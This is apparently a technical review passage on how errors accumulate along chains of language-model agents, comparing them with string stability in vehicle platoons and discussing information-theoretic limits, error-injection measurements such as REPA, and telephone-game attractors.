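A noisy link adds a new random error at each hop, and these errors might accumulate as the line gets longer. Vargas, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *On stochastic string stability with applications to platooning over additive noise channels*, studied a line of identical vehicles that keep a time headway. Each car receives its predecessor's position by radio, with random noise added. They require the mean and variance of each car's spacing error to stay bounded as the line grows, rather than setting a fixed limit on the error itself, because random noise can occasionally be very large. Bounding the mean alone would not be enough, because errors that grow in both directions can still average zero.

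They found that the condition for string stability with perfect links is essentially also the condition with noisy ones. Their equation for the spacing error ζ_i of car i shows why:

ζ_i = T·ζ_(i−1) + T·d_(i−1) − H·T·d_i

Here d_i is the noise in the position that car i receives, T is the transfer function from one car's position to the next car's, and H represents the headway. Substituting the equation into itself shows that noise entering m cars ahead is multiplied by Tᵐ(1 − H·T) by the time it reaches car i. For very slow noise, H·T is close to 1, so the factor in brackets is almost zero. For faster noise, |T| is below 1, so Tᵐ shrinks toward zero as m grows. The total variance therefore stays finite however many cars there are.

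The factor in brackets reflects the fact that when noise slowly pushes one car forward, all the cars behind it move forward too, so the gaps between them stay right. But the positions drift, and by the same equations the variance of the last car's position grows without limit, roughly as the square root of the number of cars. A constant bias is worse. If every car measures its predecessor as 10 centimetres farther ahead than it is, each gap is off by only 10 centimetres, but the fiftieth follower is 5 metres out of place.

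Similarly, each output in an agent pipeline can agree closely with the one before it while the whole chain moves away from the facts, and the distance from the facts is usually what matters. The vehicle result also assumes that the noise has zero mean and is independent from link to link. Agents built on the same model may misread a text in the same way, which would act more like the constant bias.

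### A relay that loses part of the signal at each hop

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, apply similar reasoning to language-model agents. In their simplest case the agents pass along the answer to a yes-or-no question. The signal μ measures how much better than guessing the answer is: if it is right with probability p, then μ = 2p − 1. At each hop, the receiver misreads the answer with probability ε, which multiplies the signal by γ = 1 − 2ε. After L hops

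μ(L) = γᴸ·μ(0)

A 5 percent chance of misreading at each hop gives γ = 0.9, so about a third of the signal is left after ten hops (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The table follows an answer that is certain to be correct at the start. Its last column shows how many bits of information the received answer still carries about the true one.

| Hops | Signal left | Chance that the answer is right | Information left (bits) |
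|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 95% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 86% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 80% | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 67% | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 56% | 0.01 |

This is the earlier right-or-wrong recursion with a = 0.05 and b = 0.95. The share of wrong answers rises towards 50 percent because a misreading is as likely to turn a wrong yes-or-no answer right as to turn a right one wrong. In a report full of figures, a second misreading almost never restores the original number, so the share of wrong outputs would climb higher. To keep 90 percent of the signal over ten hops, the chance of misreading would have to fall from 5 to about 0.5 percent per hop.

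For a numerical estimate, Liu and colleagues assume that each hop adds an independent error with variance σ². The mean squared error after L hops is then v(0) + L·σ², the same growth as for random errors at a gain of 1.

Both formulas assume that no agent along the chain learns anything new. Suppose instead that each agent has its own independent evidence and combines it with the estimate it receives, weighting each by its reliability. If each hop adds a variance of 1 and each agent's own evidence has a variance of 6, the squared error settles at 2. At that point, each agent receives an estimate with a variance of 3, and combining it with its own evidence brings the variance back to 2. Without the extra evidence, ten hops would add 10 to the squared error. Fairly poor evidence can therefore stop the growth, provided it is independent of what came down the chain.

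Votes from several agents can supply such evidence. In a tree where each node takes the majority of three independent answers, a weak signal grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer before transmission losses. With γ = 0.9, the net factor is 1.35, which is above 1, so the signal grows from layer to layer instead of collapsing. Errors that the agents share lower this factor.

Liu and colleagues tested these thresholds only in synthetic simulations that satisfy the model's assumptions. They suggest estimating γ by having one agent encode a known answer in a message of a given length and counting how often another agent decodes it wrongly. A constant γ is a strong assumption for text, since information kept in one summary may already be in a form that the next will keep.

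### One agent or several with the same evidence

The falling information in the table is a case of the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that an agent has read, and M a message that the agent writes from C. Mutual information, written I(Y;C), measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Since M depends on Y only through C,

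I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

No summary of the evidence can contain more information about the answer than the evidence did.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) uses the inequality to compare one agent with several. A reader who has C can write the message M and then do whatever its recipient would have done, so the best possible decision from C is at least as accurate as the best possible decision from M. A single agent that uses the full context perfectly should therefore never lose to a group that passes messages.

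The last condition matters most. Language models often overlook relevant facts in long or cluttered texts, so the agent works from a degraded version of C. The inequality does not determine whether that version is better than a good summary of the original. A message can also save work without adding information. For example, a large number determines its prime factors, but a reader who cannot factor it gains a great deal from being told them.

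Tran and Kiela tested the argument on questions that require several facts in sequence, using four models from three families. They gave a single agent and several multi-agent designs the same budget of reasoning tokens, the word fragments that a model produces before its final answer. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8 percent correct and a sequential pipeline averaged 37.9 percent. With 100 tokens, the pipeline did better, but the limit was too low for either system to reason usefully. With 10,000 tokens, debates among agents and teams with specialised roles did almost as well as the single agent, while the sequential pipeline still scored about four percentage points lower.

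An error analysis for one of the models suggests where the pipeline did worse than the single agent. Only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the pipeline was right on 72. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in the pipeline's reasoning but not in its final output.

To test the exception, Tran and Kiela corrupted the context. The pipeline did better than the single agent when they replaced 70 percent of the tokens with random ones or with a blank marker. The single agent kept a small lead when they deleted tokens at the same rate, and it also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences. Both systems seem to have worked from the same corrupted text. If so, a single agent that made ideal use of the text would still have matched the pipeline, so the pipeline's lead reflects how the model used the text rather than what the text contained.

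Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a broader version for any loop-free network of agents. Whatever roles its agents have and however they communicate, such a network cannot do better than one ideal decision maker who receives all the same outside information, including every tool result and database reply.

They also calculate how much accuracy a reader loses when a message leaves out some of the sender's evidence. Suppose that an agent's evidence makes a claim 90 percent likely in half of all cases and 50 percent likely in the other half, but the agent always writes "probably true". A reader who knows this can only assign 70 percent. Under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities given to "true" and "false", the expected loss is the average squared distance between the sender's and the reader's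 probabilities, here 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Under logarithmic scoring, the expected loss is the information about the answer that the evidence contains and the message omits, here 0.15 bits.

Along a chain of messages M₀, M₁, … M_L, the logarithmic losses simply add:

total loss = Σ I(Y; M_(l−1) | M_l)

Each term is the information about Y that the hop from M_(l−1) to M_l destroys, and no term can be negative. In the relay table, the first hop destroys 0.29 bits and all ten hops together destroy 0.91. The number of hops does not determine the total. A long chain loses nothing if its messages keep everything relevant to the decision, and one bad summary can ruin a chain of two. In a test described in a later section, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 91 percent for one agent to 22.5 percent after a relay of five.

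By the same reasoning, a reviewer that only rereads the final message cannot raise the best achievable accuracy, but one that runs a program or consults a source can. Ao and colleagues illustrated this with eight scheduling problems. A planner working from short reports got five right, as did a reviewer with the same reports. A reviewer who could open the full records got all eight right. Calculation showed that the decisions based on reports alone already had the lowest possible chance of error, so more thought would not have helped. Eight cases is a very small sample. Also, agents in most real pipelines are far from using their information perfectly, so a second look at the same text may still catch mistakes.

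### When splitting a long task pays

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, try to calculate where the exception begins. In their model, one agent on a long task makes more mistakes as its context fills up. A chain of agents avoids this because each one starts with a short context, but every handoff loses something. They measure both effects as negative logarithms of success probabilities, which turns a product over many steps into a sum. A step that fails with probability ε adds −ln(1 − ε) to the total.

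Let each step add k tokens to the context, let each extra token raise the cost of a step by λ (here a slope, not a growth factor), and let a handoff note contain s tokens and cost h. At step t, the single agent's context is longer than a fresh agent's by k(t − 1) − s tokens. Multiplying by λ and adding up steps 2 to L gives the single agent's extra cost, (L − 1)(λkL/2 − λs). The chain pays for L − 1 handoffs instead, a cost of (L − 1)h. It therefore wins when

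L > 2(h + λs)/(λk)

In the running example, an agent checks a ledger in which each transaction adds k = 400 tokens. With λ = 0.000005, s = 300 and h = 0.02, one agent is better up to 21 transactions, and a chain that hands off after every transaction is better from 22 on. Handing off after every step is usually too frequent, and for long tasks the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/(λk)), which is between four and five here. If the error rate does not depend on context length, λ is zero and a chain is never better than one agent, which agrees with Tran and Kiela's conclusion for a perfect reader.

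Handoffs also limit how long a chain can be. Even if every step were otherwise perfect, the chance of success could not exceed e^(−(L−1)h). With h = 0.02, the chance of success after a hundred handoffs is at most 14 percent. A task of a million steps needs an h of about one in a million, so each agent must pass on the complete state of the task instead of a summary.

Anchan and Sen then ran real ledgers with a small open model, gpt-oss-20b. The single agent's failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7 percent with fewer than 2,000 tokens of context to 71 percent above 36,000. They used this curve and a separate measurement of handoffs to predict that a chain of agents handling five transactions each would start to outperform the single agent at 10 transactions. The table gives the share of 100 ledgers on which a system got every transaction right and passed every balance on unchanged, leaving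 out fees.

| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Chain, predicted | Chain, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The chain beat the single agent at every length, and the predictions were within nine percentage points of the results. But all three lengths lie beyond the predicted crossover, so the runs do not show whether the single agent wins on shorter ledgers. The loss per handoff is also uncertain, with a best estimate of 0.036 and an interval from −0.10 to 0.18 that includes zero. Anchan and Sen settled the details of the analysis only after all the runs were complete, which makes the close match weaker evidence for the predictions. The matched budget also excluded the agents' notes, so the chain generated more text than the single agent at 20 and 50 transactions.

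Fees were left out because they show inherited error so strongly. A fee is a percentage of the current balance, so once the balance is wrong, every later fee is wrong too. In the chain, the failure rate on fees rose from 7 percent in the first ten transactions to 72 percent after the fiftieth, although each agent's context stayed short. Late fees failed in 3 of 55 cases when the incoming balance was correct and in 283 of 340 when it was wrong.

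### A language model inside a control loop

Some engineers now let a language model adjust the settings of a physical system, such as a vehicle or a power grid. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys this work and describes it in terms of networked control. In this scheme, the language model is a slow supervisor that sets targets, limits or other parameters every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller keeps the system stable from one millisecond to the next.

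The time between calls to the model varies and is never shorter than the time the model takes to answer. The controller keeps its last parameters until new ones arrive, even if a call fails. By the time an answer arrives, the data behind it are out of date. If a model sets a car's target speed every ten seconds, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres between updates. Control theory has tools for handling delays, lost messages and irregular updates.

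A false output needs separate treatment because the controller accepts it as valid. Du and Chan write the model's parameters as θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal choice and δ the error, and they assume that large errors are rare:

P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε)

Here β(ε) is an upper bound on the probability of an error larger than ε. A further assumption is that an error δ in the parameters changes the controller's commands by at most a fixed multiple of ‖δ‖. The language model's mistakes then act like any other bounded disturbance, such as wind.

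If the conventional loop also tolerates bounded disturbances, the whole system stays near its intended state. How near depends on the size of the model's errors and the time between calls. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because each real system would have to satisfy the assumptions. They call the widespread lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

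The assumptions are hard to satisfy. If a limit holds with 99 percent probability for each call, the probability that it fails at least once in 100 independent calls is 63 percent. Smoothness is also doubtful for some of the parameters that Du and Chan allow. If the model chooses between operating modes, a choice cannot be slightly wrong, and the controller keeps the wrong mode until the next call. A filter that blocks unsafe commands can limit the damage, but the guarantee then comes from the filter.

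Even a proven guarantee of this kind would establish stability over time for one supervised system, not string stability for a row of them.

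## Measuring how much a language-model agent amplifies an error

An engineer can measure a car's gain by recording its speed and the speed of the car ahead. Text has no natural scale like speed, so before measuring a language-model agent's gain, an experimenter must define it by deciding which differences between two texts count as errors, who or what scores them, and what to compare the agent's output with. These choices can determine whether an error appears to grow or shrink.

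### What counts as an error

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) traces a false finding to how an error was defined. In the experiment, one agent wrote a trip itinerary, a second arranged flights and hotels, and a third covered weather and restaurants. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. A language model compared the agents' outputs with six facts and flagged every statement that contradicted one, even if the statement only reported a teammate's error. When the agents received each other's full outputs, the share of flagged facts rose from 28.9 to 55.4 percent. An earlier version of the study wrongly attributed a similar rise to one agent's error contaminating its teammates.

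But the flags did not distinguish a planner that books a hotel in Lisbon from one that writes, "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona". Three other language models therefore relabelled the saved outputs, separating false values that an output asserts from those it attributes to another source. Sharing the outputs raised the error rate by 20 percentage points when both kinds counted as errors, but changed it by −2.1 points (95 percent interval −4.6 to +0.4) when only assertions counted. Of 50 outputs by the planner and the advisor, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source and none asserted it.

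The original score could rise this much without any agent adopting the error. The destination and the arrival airport are two of the six facts, and the planner and advisor wrote five of every eight outputs the judge saw. If all their outputs mention the false destination and airport, the error rate rises by 2/6 × 5/8, or 20.8 percentage points. In the experiment, such mentions added 20.4 points. The booking agent's teammates mentioned its error almost every time but never asserted it.

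The result does not show that agents rarely adopt each other's errors. Only ten trials used full sharing, no human has checked the labels, and the agents had instructions to flag discrepancies. In later trials, asserted errors fell by 5.1 points when two judges had to agree and rose by 1.6 points when either judge was enough.

### Comparing two runs of the same task

Yu and colleagues developed REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), which measures how individual agents respond to errors and uses the results to predict how a whole workflow will respond. It compares two runs of the same task that differ only in an injected error, such as a changed date or quantity. A language model, called the observer, examines every agent's input and output in both runs and scores the differences from 0 to 1 on four channels: factual errors, hallucination (invented content), unfaithfulness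 to the sources, and irrelevance to the task.

From many such pairs, REPA fits two matrices for each agent:

x_in = A·f

x_out = M·x_in

The vector f lists the changes in the task material and in earlier agents' outputs, any of which could reach the agent. Matrix A describes how these changes appear in the agent's input, and matrix M describes how the agent responds to that input. When an error is missing from the agent's output, the two matrices distinguish whether it never reached the agent or the agent rejected it. M can also link channels. For example, one of its entries gives the amount of invented content in the output when the input contains a wrong fact.

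For a chain of three agents, the predicted change in the final output is

x_out(3) = M₃A₃ · M₂A₂ · M₁A₁ · z

where z is the measured change at the source. In a workflow with branches, REPA adds up the products for all the paths from the source to the final output. If agents exchange messages over several rounds, each turn counts as a separate step, so every path has an end. The prediction for a new question uses no measurements from later agents.

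Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three Qwen models in six workflows: a sequential chain, parallel voting, debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh. The main tests used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The table compares REPA with three simpler methods that go straight from the source to the final output. A rank correlation of 1 means a method ranked the test conditions by sensitivity to errors in exactly the right order, and 0 means its ranking was no better than chance.

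| Method | Rank correlation, 9 billion parameters | Rank correlation, 14 billion | Rank correlation, 122 billion | Prediction error, average of the three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gain for all channels | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| One gain per channel | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Direct regression, with links between channels | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| REPA | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.23 |

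REPA's average rank correlation was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for direct regression. A single gain, as in the scalar recursion, predicted the order poorly. REPA was only slightly better than direct regression at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.23 against 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

REPA's lead in ranking may come partly from information that direct regression did not have. REPA has separate terms for errors that reached all the agents and errors that reached only one, whereas the regression pooled them. The distinction matters because average accuracy over the six workflows fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all agents saw the injected error, but by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent saw it.

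The larger losses are weak evidence about propagation, because the error reached the agents directly instead of passing from one to the next. The smaller losses may partly reflect the correct material that the other agents still had. A stronger model did not remove the problem. The largest model was the most accurate without injected errors, but its multi-agent workflows still lost 21 to 33 points when every agent saw the error. Workflows also differed. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the mesh fell from 38 to 8 percent correct and the feedback loop only from 34 to 28. (A later section compares chains, stars and meshes.)

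Yu and colleagues ran a broader test on HotpotQA, two similar question sets, and questions on seven subjects such as DNA and blockchain. Across these ten settings, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, while the average prediction error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. For photosynthesis, the correlation was 0.82 but the average error was 0.39. A developer could use such predictions to choose the more robust of two workflows, but not to guarantee that an error stays below a limit.

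REPA's inaccuracies can also build up along a chain, because any change the matrices don't account for at one agent passes through all the later ones. Suppose the unexplained change is 0.05 at each of ten hops, always in the same direction. The final prediction is then off by 0.22 if the gain is 0.8, and by 1.3, which is more than the whole scale, if the gain is 1.2.

The measurements can still help with repairs. Giving retrieved evidence to one agent chosen with REPA raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over no retrieval and used 16 percent more tokens. In another test, Yu and colleagues disabled agents by changing their prompts, which reduced accuracy from 32 to 17 percent. Restoring one prompt chosen with REPA raised it to 31 percent. That choice relied on a separate model with a single score per agent, so the result does not confirm the four-channel predictions.

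### Errors in the measurement itself

To check the observer, Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 score 200 pairs of outputs under two different prompts. They measured agreement with a concordance coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and, unlike ordinary correlation, is lower when one judge scores consistently higher than the other. The observer they chose, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, reached 0.87 for factual errors and 0.60 for hallucination. The two reference models agreed with each other at 0.93 and 0.75, so hallucination was harder to score consistently for all three models.

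No human scored the pairs, and a bias common to all three models would not lower the agreement. The check also does not cover the predictions in the table above, which came from an older scoring procedure. In that procedure, the observer received a description of the intended error and an instruction not to treat it as evidence.

Random noise in the scores can make an agent that amplifies errors appear to damp them. If noise accounts for a quarter of the average squared input score and is independent of the noise in the output score, the fitted gain is three quarters of the true gain, so a true gain of 1.2 appears as 0.9.

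REPA also has no term for changes an agent adds by itself. Comparing two runs cancels any mistake the agent makes in both, but not chance differences between them. Suppose an agent passes on 0.8 of a change and adds 0.1 of its own. Input changes of 0.2 and 0.8 then become output changes of 0.26 and 0.74, and the best-fitting line through zero has a slope of 0.95. Using this slope, a change of 0.2 would shrink to 0.15 over five such agents, but it actually grows to 0.40. Comparing two runs of the unaltered task would estimate how much of the change does not depend on the injected error.

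### An error that grows before it shrinks

A matrix can amplify an error even if all its eigenvalues are below 1. Take an agent with two channels, invented claims and wrong facts, and this response matrix M:

| | Per invented claim in the input | Per wrong fact in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Invented claims in the output | 0.5 | 2 |
| Wrong facts in the output | 0 | 0.5 |

The agent removes half of each kind of error, averaged over many runs, but it also invents two claims for each wrong fact, for example to explain a false figure. Both eigenvalues of M are 0.5, so errors eventually fade as more such agents follow one another. The spectral radius does not show that errors can grow first. A single wrong fact becomes two invented claims and half a wrong fact after one hop. After n hops there are 4n·0.5ⁿ invented claims.

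| Hops | Invented claims | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.001 |

The total falls below its starting value only at the fifth hop, so in a chain of four such agents the final output contains more error than the original input. An experimenter who injected only invented claims would measure a gain of 0.5 at every hop and miss the growth.

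Mathematicians call this effect non-normal amplification. It can occur when a matrix has no full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (2026) explains that eigenvalues still determine the long-run behaviour of such systems, but an error may grow for a time even if every eigenvalue indicates decay. *Topological resilience in non-normal networked systems* (2017) compares two continuous-time systems with the same leading eigenvalue, −1. One has a maximum initial growth rate of −0.79, so every disturbance shrinks from the start. The other has a rate of +3.52, so some disturbances grow before they decay. Agent chains may be prone to this effect because influence runs in only one direction. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, derives stability limits for agents that influence each other equally, and cautions that these limits do not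 generally cover one-way influence.

A safer measure for a short chain is the largest singular value of each matrix, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can multiply the length of an error vector. For M, this is 2.12. If the value is at most 1 at every hop, no error can grow in length along the chain. The test is cautious because a value above 1 shows only that some mixture of errors grows at that hop.

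When agents differ, their individual eigenvalues can be misleading even about the long-run growth of errors. Suppose that a second type of agent also halves both kinds of error but turns each invented claim into two additional wrong facts. Its eigenvalues are again 0.5. Errors would shrink toward zero in a chain made entirely of either type, but in a chain that alternates between the two, they eventually grow by a factor of 4.49 with every pair of agents.

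Control engineers have found a similar problem in lines of vehicles. *Nonzero bound on Fiedler eigenvalue causes exponential growth of H-infinity norm* (Herman, Martinec and colleagues, 2014) studies lines in which each car responds to the gaps ahead and behind, but more strongly to the one ahead. It proves that the peak gain from the leader to the last car can grow exponentially with the number of cars. This happens even though the nonzero eigenvalues of the matrix that describes the links stay above a fixed positive bound at any length, which usually suggests that the line settles well. The line's transfer function is a product with one factor per nonzero eigenvalue, and at a certain frequency every factor has a magnitude above 1. No linear controller prevents this growth if the cars have the usual dynamics, in which position is acceleration integrated twice.

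### Correct and incorrect senders

REPA requires an injected error and a second run. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead use a single completed run to estimate the probability that each agent's output is wrong. Their method, IE-Prop, calculates the receiver's risk r_v from the sender's risk r_p:

r_v = σ(c + (1 − r_p)·δ₀ + r_p·δ₁)

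Here c reflects the receiver's own uncertainty, such as its stated confidence. A neural network uses the exchange between the two agents to estimate two adjustments, δ₀ for a correct sender and δ₁ for an incorrect one. The function σ converts the result from log-odds into a probability. A negative δ₁ can represent a receiver that notices the sender's mistake and corrects it. Ganguly and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that could never lower the receiver's estimated risk when the sender's risk rose.

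The adjustments play a similar role to the two error probabilities in the right-or-wrong recursion, but they can vary with each exchange. If c = −2, δ₀ = −1 and δ₁ = 2, the receiver's risk is 5 percent after a correct message and 50 percent after an incorrect one. If the sender has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, the weighted average is 18 percent. IE-Prop gives 11 percent because it averages the log-odds before converting them. This shortcut saves work when an agent has many senders, but in a chain the exact calculation is just as easy.

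Ganguly and colleagues tested IE-Prop on systems of four agents built from small Qwen3 models. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On two question sets, IE-Prop outperformed a method that read only the receiver's text in 46 of 54 comparisons. In sequential systems, carrying risk forward from all earlier agents, rather than using only the immediate sender's own uncertainty, raised the average AUROC from 0.631 to 0.655, though the abstract gives the gain as 0.03. Earlier hops therefore contain useful information, but the method still often ranks a right answer as riskier than a wrong one.

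The learned adjustments do not measure how an agent responds to an error. Ganguly and colleagues gave the trained method the true correctness of every sender, then reversed those labels. The reversal lowered AUROC by 0.27 in sequential systems, as expected, but raised it by 0.28 in hierarchies, so the two adjustments did not have their intended meanings. Additional training with the true labels corrected this but barely changed the accuracy of the predictions. IE-Prop may help a developer decide which outputs to recheck, but estimating a gain requires an intervention such as REPA's injected errors.

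### Which vehicle assumptions hold for agents

The frequency test for vehicles assumes linearity, but text agents can respond less or more than proportionally to an error. A reviewer might accept costs of $71.2 billion but reject $712 billion as absurd, so the larger error would have a gain of zero. In another case, one changed digit might reverse a recommendation. REPA's matrices may still describe average scores reasonably well, and Yu and colleagues do not claim that text generation itself is linear. An experimenter can test for linearity by injecting errors of several sizes and checking whether the gain stays the same.

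String stability also applies to nonlinear systems. *On L∞ string stability of nonlinear bidirectional asymmetric heterogeneous platoon systems* (2018), for instance, studies nonlinear lines of dissimilar vehicles. The single-vehicle test of Besselink and Johansson requires only an upper limit on how strongly each vehicle responds to the one ahead. Even this requirement is hard to meet for an agent whose answer can flip when one word of its input changes.

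Many vehicle proofs also assume identical vehicles, but agents with the same model and prompt can behave differently. Qi and Guan (2026), in *Sustained Heterogeneity*, simulated 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres long, with the language model GLM-4-Flash adjusting each car's target speed every half second. All the cars started with the same speed, spacing and instructions, but the first round of decisions produced nine different target speeds. Stop-and-go waves followed, with a standard deviation in speed of 2.12 metres per second, compared with less than 0.001 for a conventional driving model. Lowering the language model's sampling temperature from 0.6 to 0.1, which makes its choices less random, reduced the standard deviation only to 1.97.

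In five repeated runs, no car consistently chose higher or lower speeds than the others, so the differences act more like a fresh disturbance at every agent than like fixed differences between vehicles. Qi and Guan rule out string instability as the cause because conventional simulated drivers stayed stable, or almost stable, under delays. But those tests replaced the language model instead of measuring its gain from one car to the next, so the language-model drivers may have amplified disturbances as well as created them.

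In most pipelines, the agents also have different jobs, so no single gain applies. Maloyan therefore replaces the power in the right-or-wrong formula with a product of the agents' separate success rates. If two agents each have an error rate of 2 percent and a third has one of 20 percent, the chain is wrong 23 percent of the time, assuming no repairs. Improving the third agent would help far more than improving the other two.

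The usual error scores cannot exceed 1, which can also hide amplification when the injected errors are large. An agent that doubles errors turns a score of 0.3 into 0.6, but it can raise a score of 0.6 only to 1. The measured gain falls from 2 to 1.67, and for an input score of 0.9 it is 1.11. A common bound on the scores is also meaningless by itself, because the scores in every chain are at most 1.

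The useful test is whether small errors stay small. Formally, for any limit on the final error, however strict, there must be a starting size below which every initial error stays within that limit. Errors in text cannot be arbitrarily small, because the smallest is a changed word or digit. A developer can instead choose a tolerable final error and test whether realistic initial errors stay below it.

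Vehicle controllers also have a known reference, the intended gap, while a question can have several good answers. REPA's reference is the output of the run without the injected error, which may itself be wrong. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the mesh and feedback workflows answered fewer than 40 percent of the questions correctly even without an injected error, so most of their reference answers were wrong. If the two runs give different false dates, the change is large but the answer is no worse. Yu and colleagues therefore also score the severity of the errors in each output separately, which can distinguish harmful changes from harmless or helpful ones.

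### What a finite chain can show

String stability requires one bound for every length, so vehicles can join or leave a line without affecting its stability, which Besselink and Johansson point out is a practical advantage. Most experiments with language-model agents use only a few agents, and their developers may never need more. For a fixed pipeline of four agents, how much an error actually grows across those four matters more than whether the design would be stable with a thousand.

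Measurements on a short chain cannot establish a bound on the error for chains of all lengths. After four hops, a gain of 0.98 per hop leaves 92 percent of an error and a gain of 1.02 leaves 108 percent, a difference that noisy scores could easily hide. After fifty hops, the figures are 36 and 269 percent. A decrease over a short chain may also be temporary, as it was in the cruise-control simulations by Gunter and colleagues. Itkin cautions that variations in error over a limited number of rounds do not test long-run stability.

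More measurements improve the estimate only slowly. For a simple gain based on how many sentences differ, Yu and colleagues found that the uncertainty with 100 measurements was 19 to 24 percent of the uncertainty with five, close to the 22 percent expected from random sampling alone. If 100 measurements put a gain at 0.95, give or take 0.1, anywhere from 20 to 163 percent of the initial error could remain after ten hops. Halving the 0.1 margin would take about 400 measurements.

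A test on a finite chain can show directly that an error grows over the tested length, as the eight-car road test by Gunter and colleagues did without a fitted equation. Identical linear vehicles would have the same gain at every later hop, but with language-model agents the growth might stop because larger errors are easier to notice.

Testing a single agent on a wide range of inputs can give better evidence about long chains than testing one short chain. If an agent's gain were below 1 for every error it could receive, and its own fresh errors were limited, Besselink and Johansson's theorem implies that developers could connect any number of such agents and the error would stay bounded. No experiment can try every input, but the sample should at least include the kind of text that agents produce late in a chain. An experimenter can generate such text by passing an output repeatedly through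 copies of the same agent, and can measure the gain at each hop. If the gain at the tenth hop differs from the gain at the first, multiplying first-hop gains will give a misleading forecast.

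## What is lost when agents relay a message

In some chains, the agents only have to pass a message on. The correct output is then the original message, so an experimenter can measure the loss at every hop by comparing the current message with the original. Psychologists have studied chains of people this way since the 1930s, and the children's game of telephone follows the same pattern.

### Attractors

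Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, replaced the people with language models. Each agent received the previous agent's text and an instruction to rephrase it without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The study used six models and 20 starting texts, and each chain was 50 agents long. Automatic tools scored every version for toxicity, positivity, length and difficulty.

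Chains that started from very different texts often moved towards the same score, which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. To locate it, they fitted a straight line that predicts the final score y from the starting score x:

y = I + s·x

If a second chain of 50 agents continued from the final text, the same formula would apply again. As long as s lies between −1 and 1, the score would eventually settle at

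x* = I/(1 − s)

This is the attractor's position, and 1 − s is its strength. The expression has the same form as the earlier error floor, d/(1 − g). Here s is the gain of the whole chain, so an s of 0.5 corresponds to a gain of about 0.986 per hop.

By this definition, every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor. Looser instructions produced stronger attractors, with "continue" producing the strongest, followed by "take inspiration" and then "rephrase". Among the properties, toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost zero. On average, GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B shortened texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B lengthened them. Results from a single hop could also be misleading. When the agents took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B produced less toxic versions than Llama3-8B at the first hop, but after nine hops Llama3-8B's were much less toxic.

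An attractor brings texts closer to one another while moving most of them away from their originals. Two texts that start x₁ − x₂ apart end s·(x₁ − x₂) apart, but each moves (1 − s)·(x* − x) from its starting point x. If the attractor x* is at 4 and s is 0.1, texts that start at 2 and 8 end at 3.8 and 4.4. The difference between them has shrunk from 6 to 0.6, but the second text is now 3.6 points from where it began.

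A relay can therefore have both low gain and low fidelity. A relay that always wrote the same sentence would have an s of 0 because it would remove every error, along with everything true, whereas a perfect relay would have an s of exactly 1 and pass on every error at full size. In a platoon, a gain below 1 is good because the controllers pull each car towards its intended gap. A relay agent that cannot consult the source has no such target, so its texts may converge on something false or empty.

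An attractor can also be a cycle. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a text 15 times in a row. The wording soon began to alternate, with each version resembling the one two steps earlier. On a scale where 1 means exact repetition, this resemblance averaged 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for Llama3-70B. The cycle persisted when the researchers switched prompts at random or had four models take turns, so mixing models may not prevent convergence. Their procedure probably strengthened the cycle by always passing on the most probable of ten candidate paraphrases. Models with stronger cycles tended to preserve more of the meaning, so repetitive wording does not necessarily mean lost facts.

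### Texts that converge and lose facts

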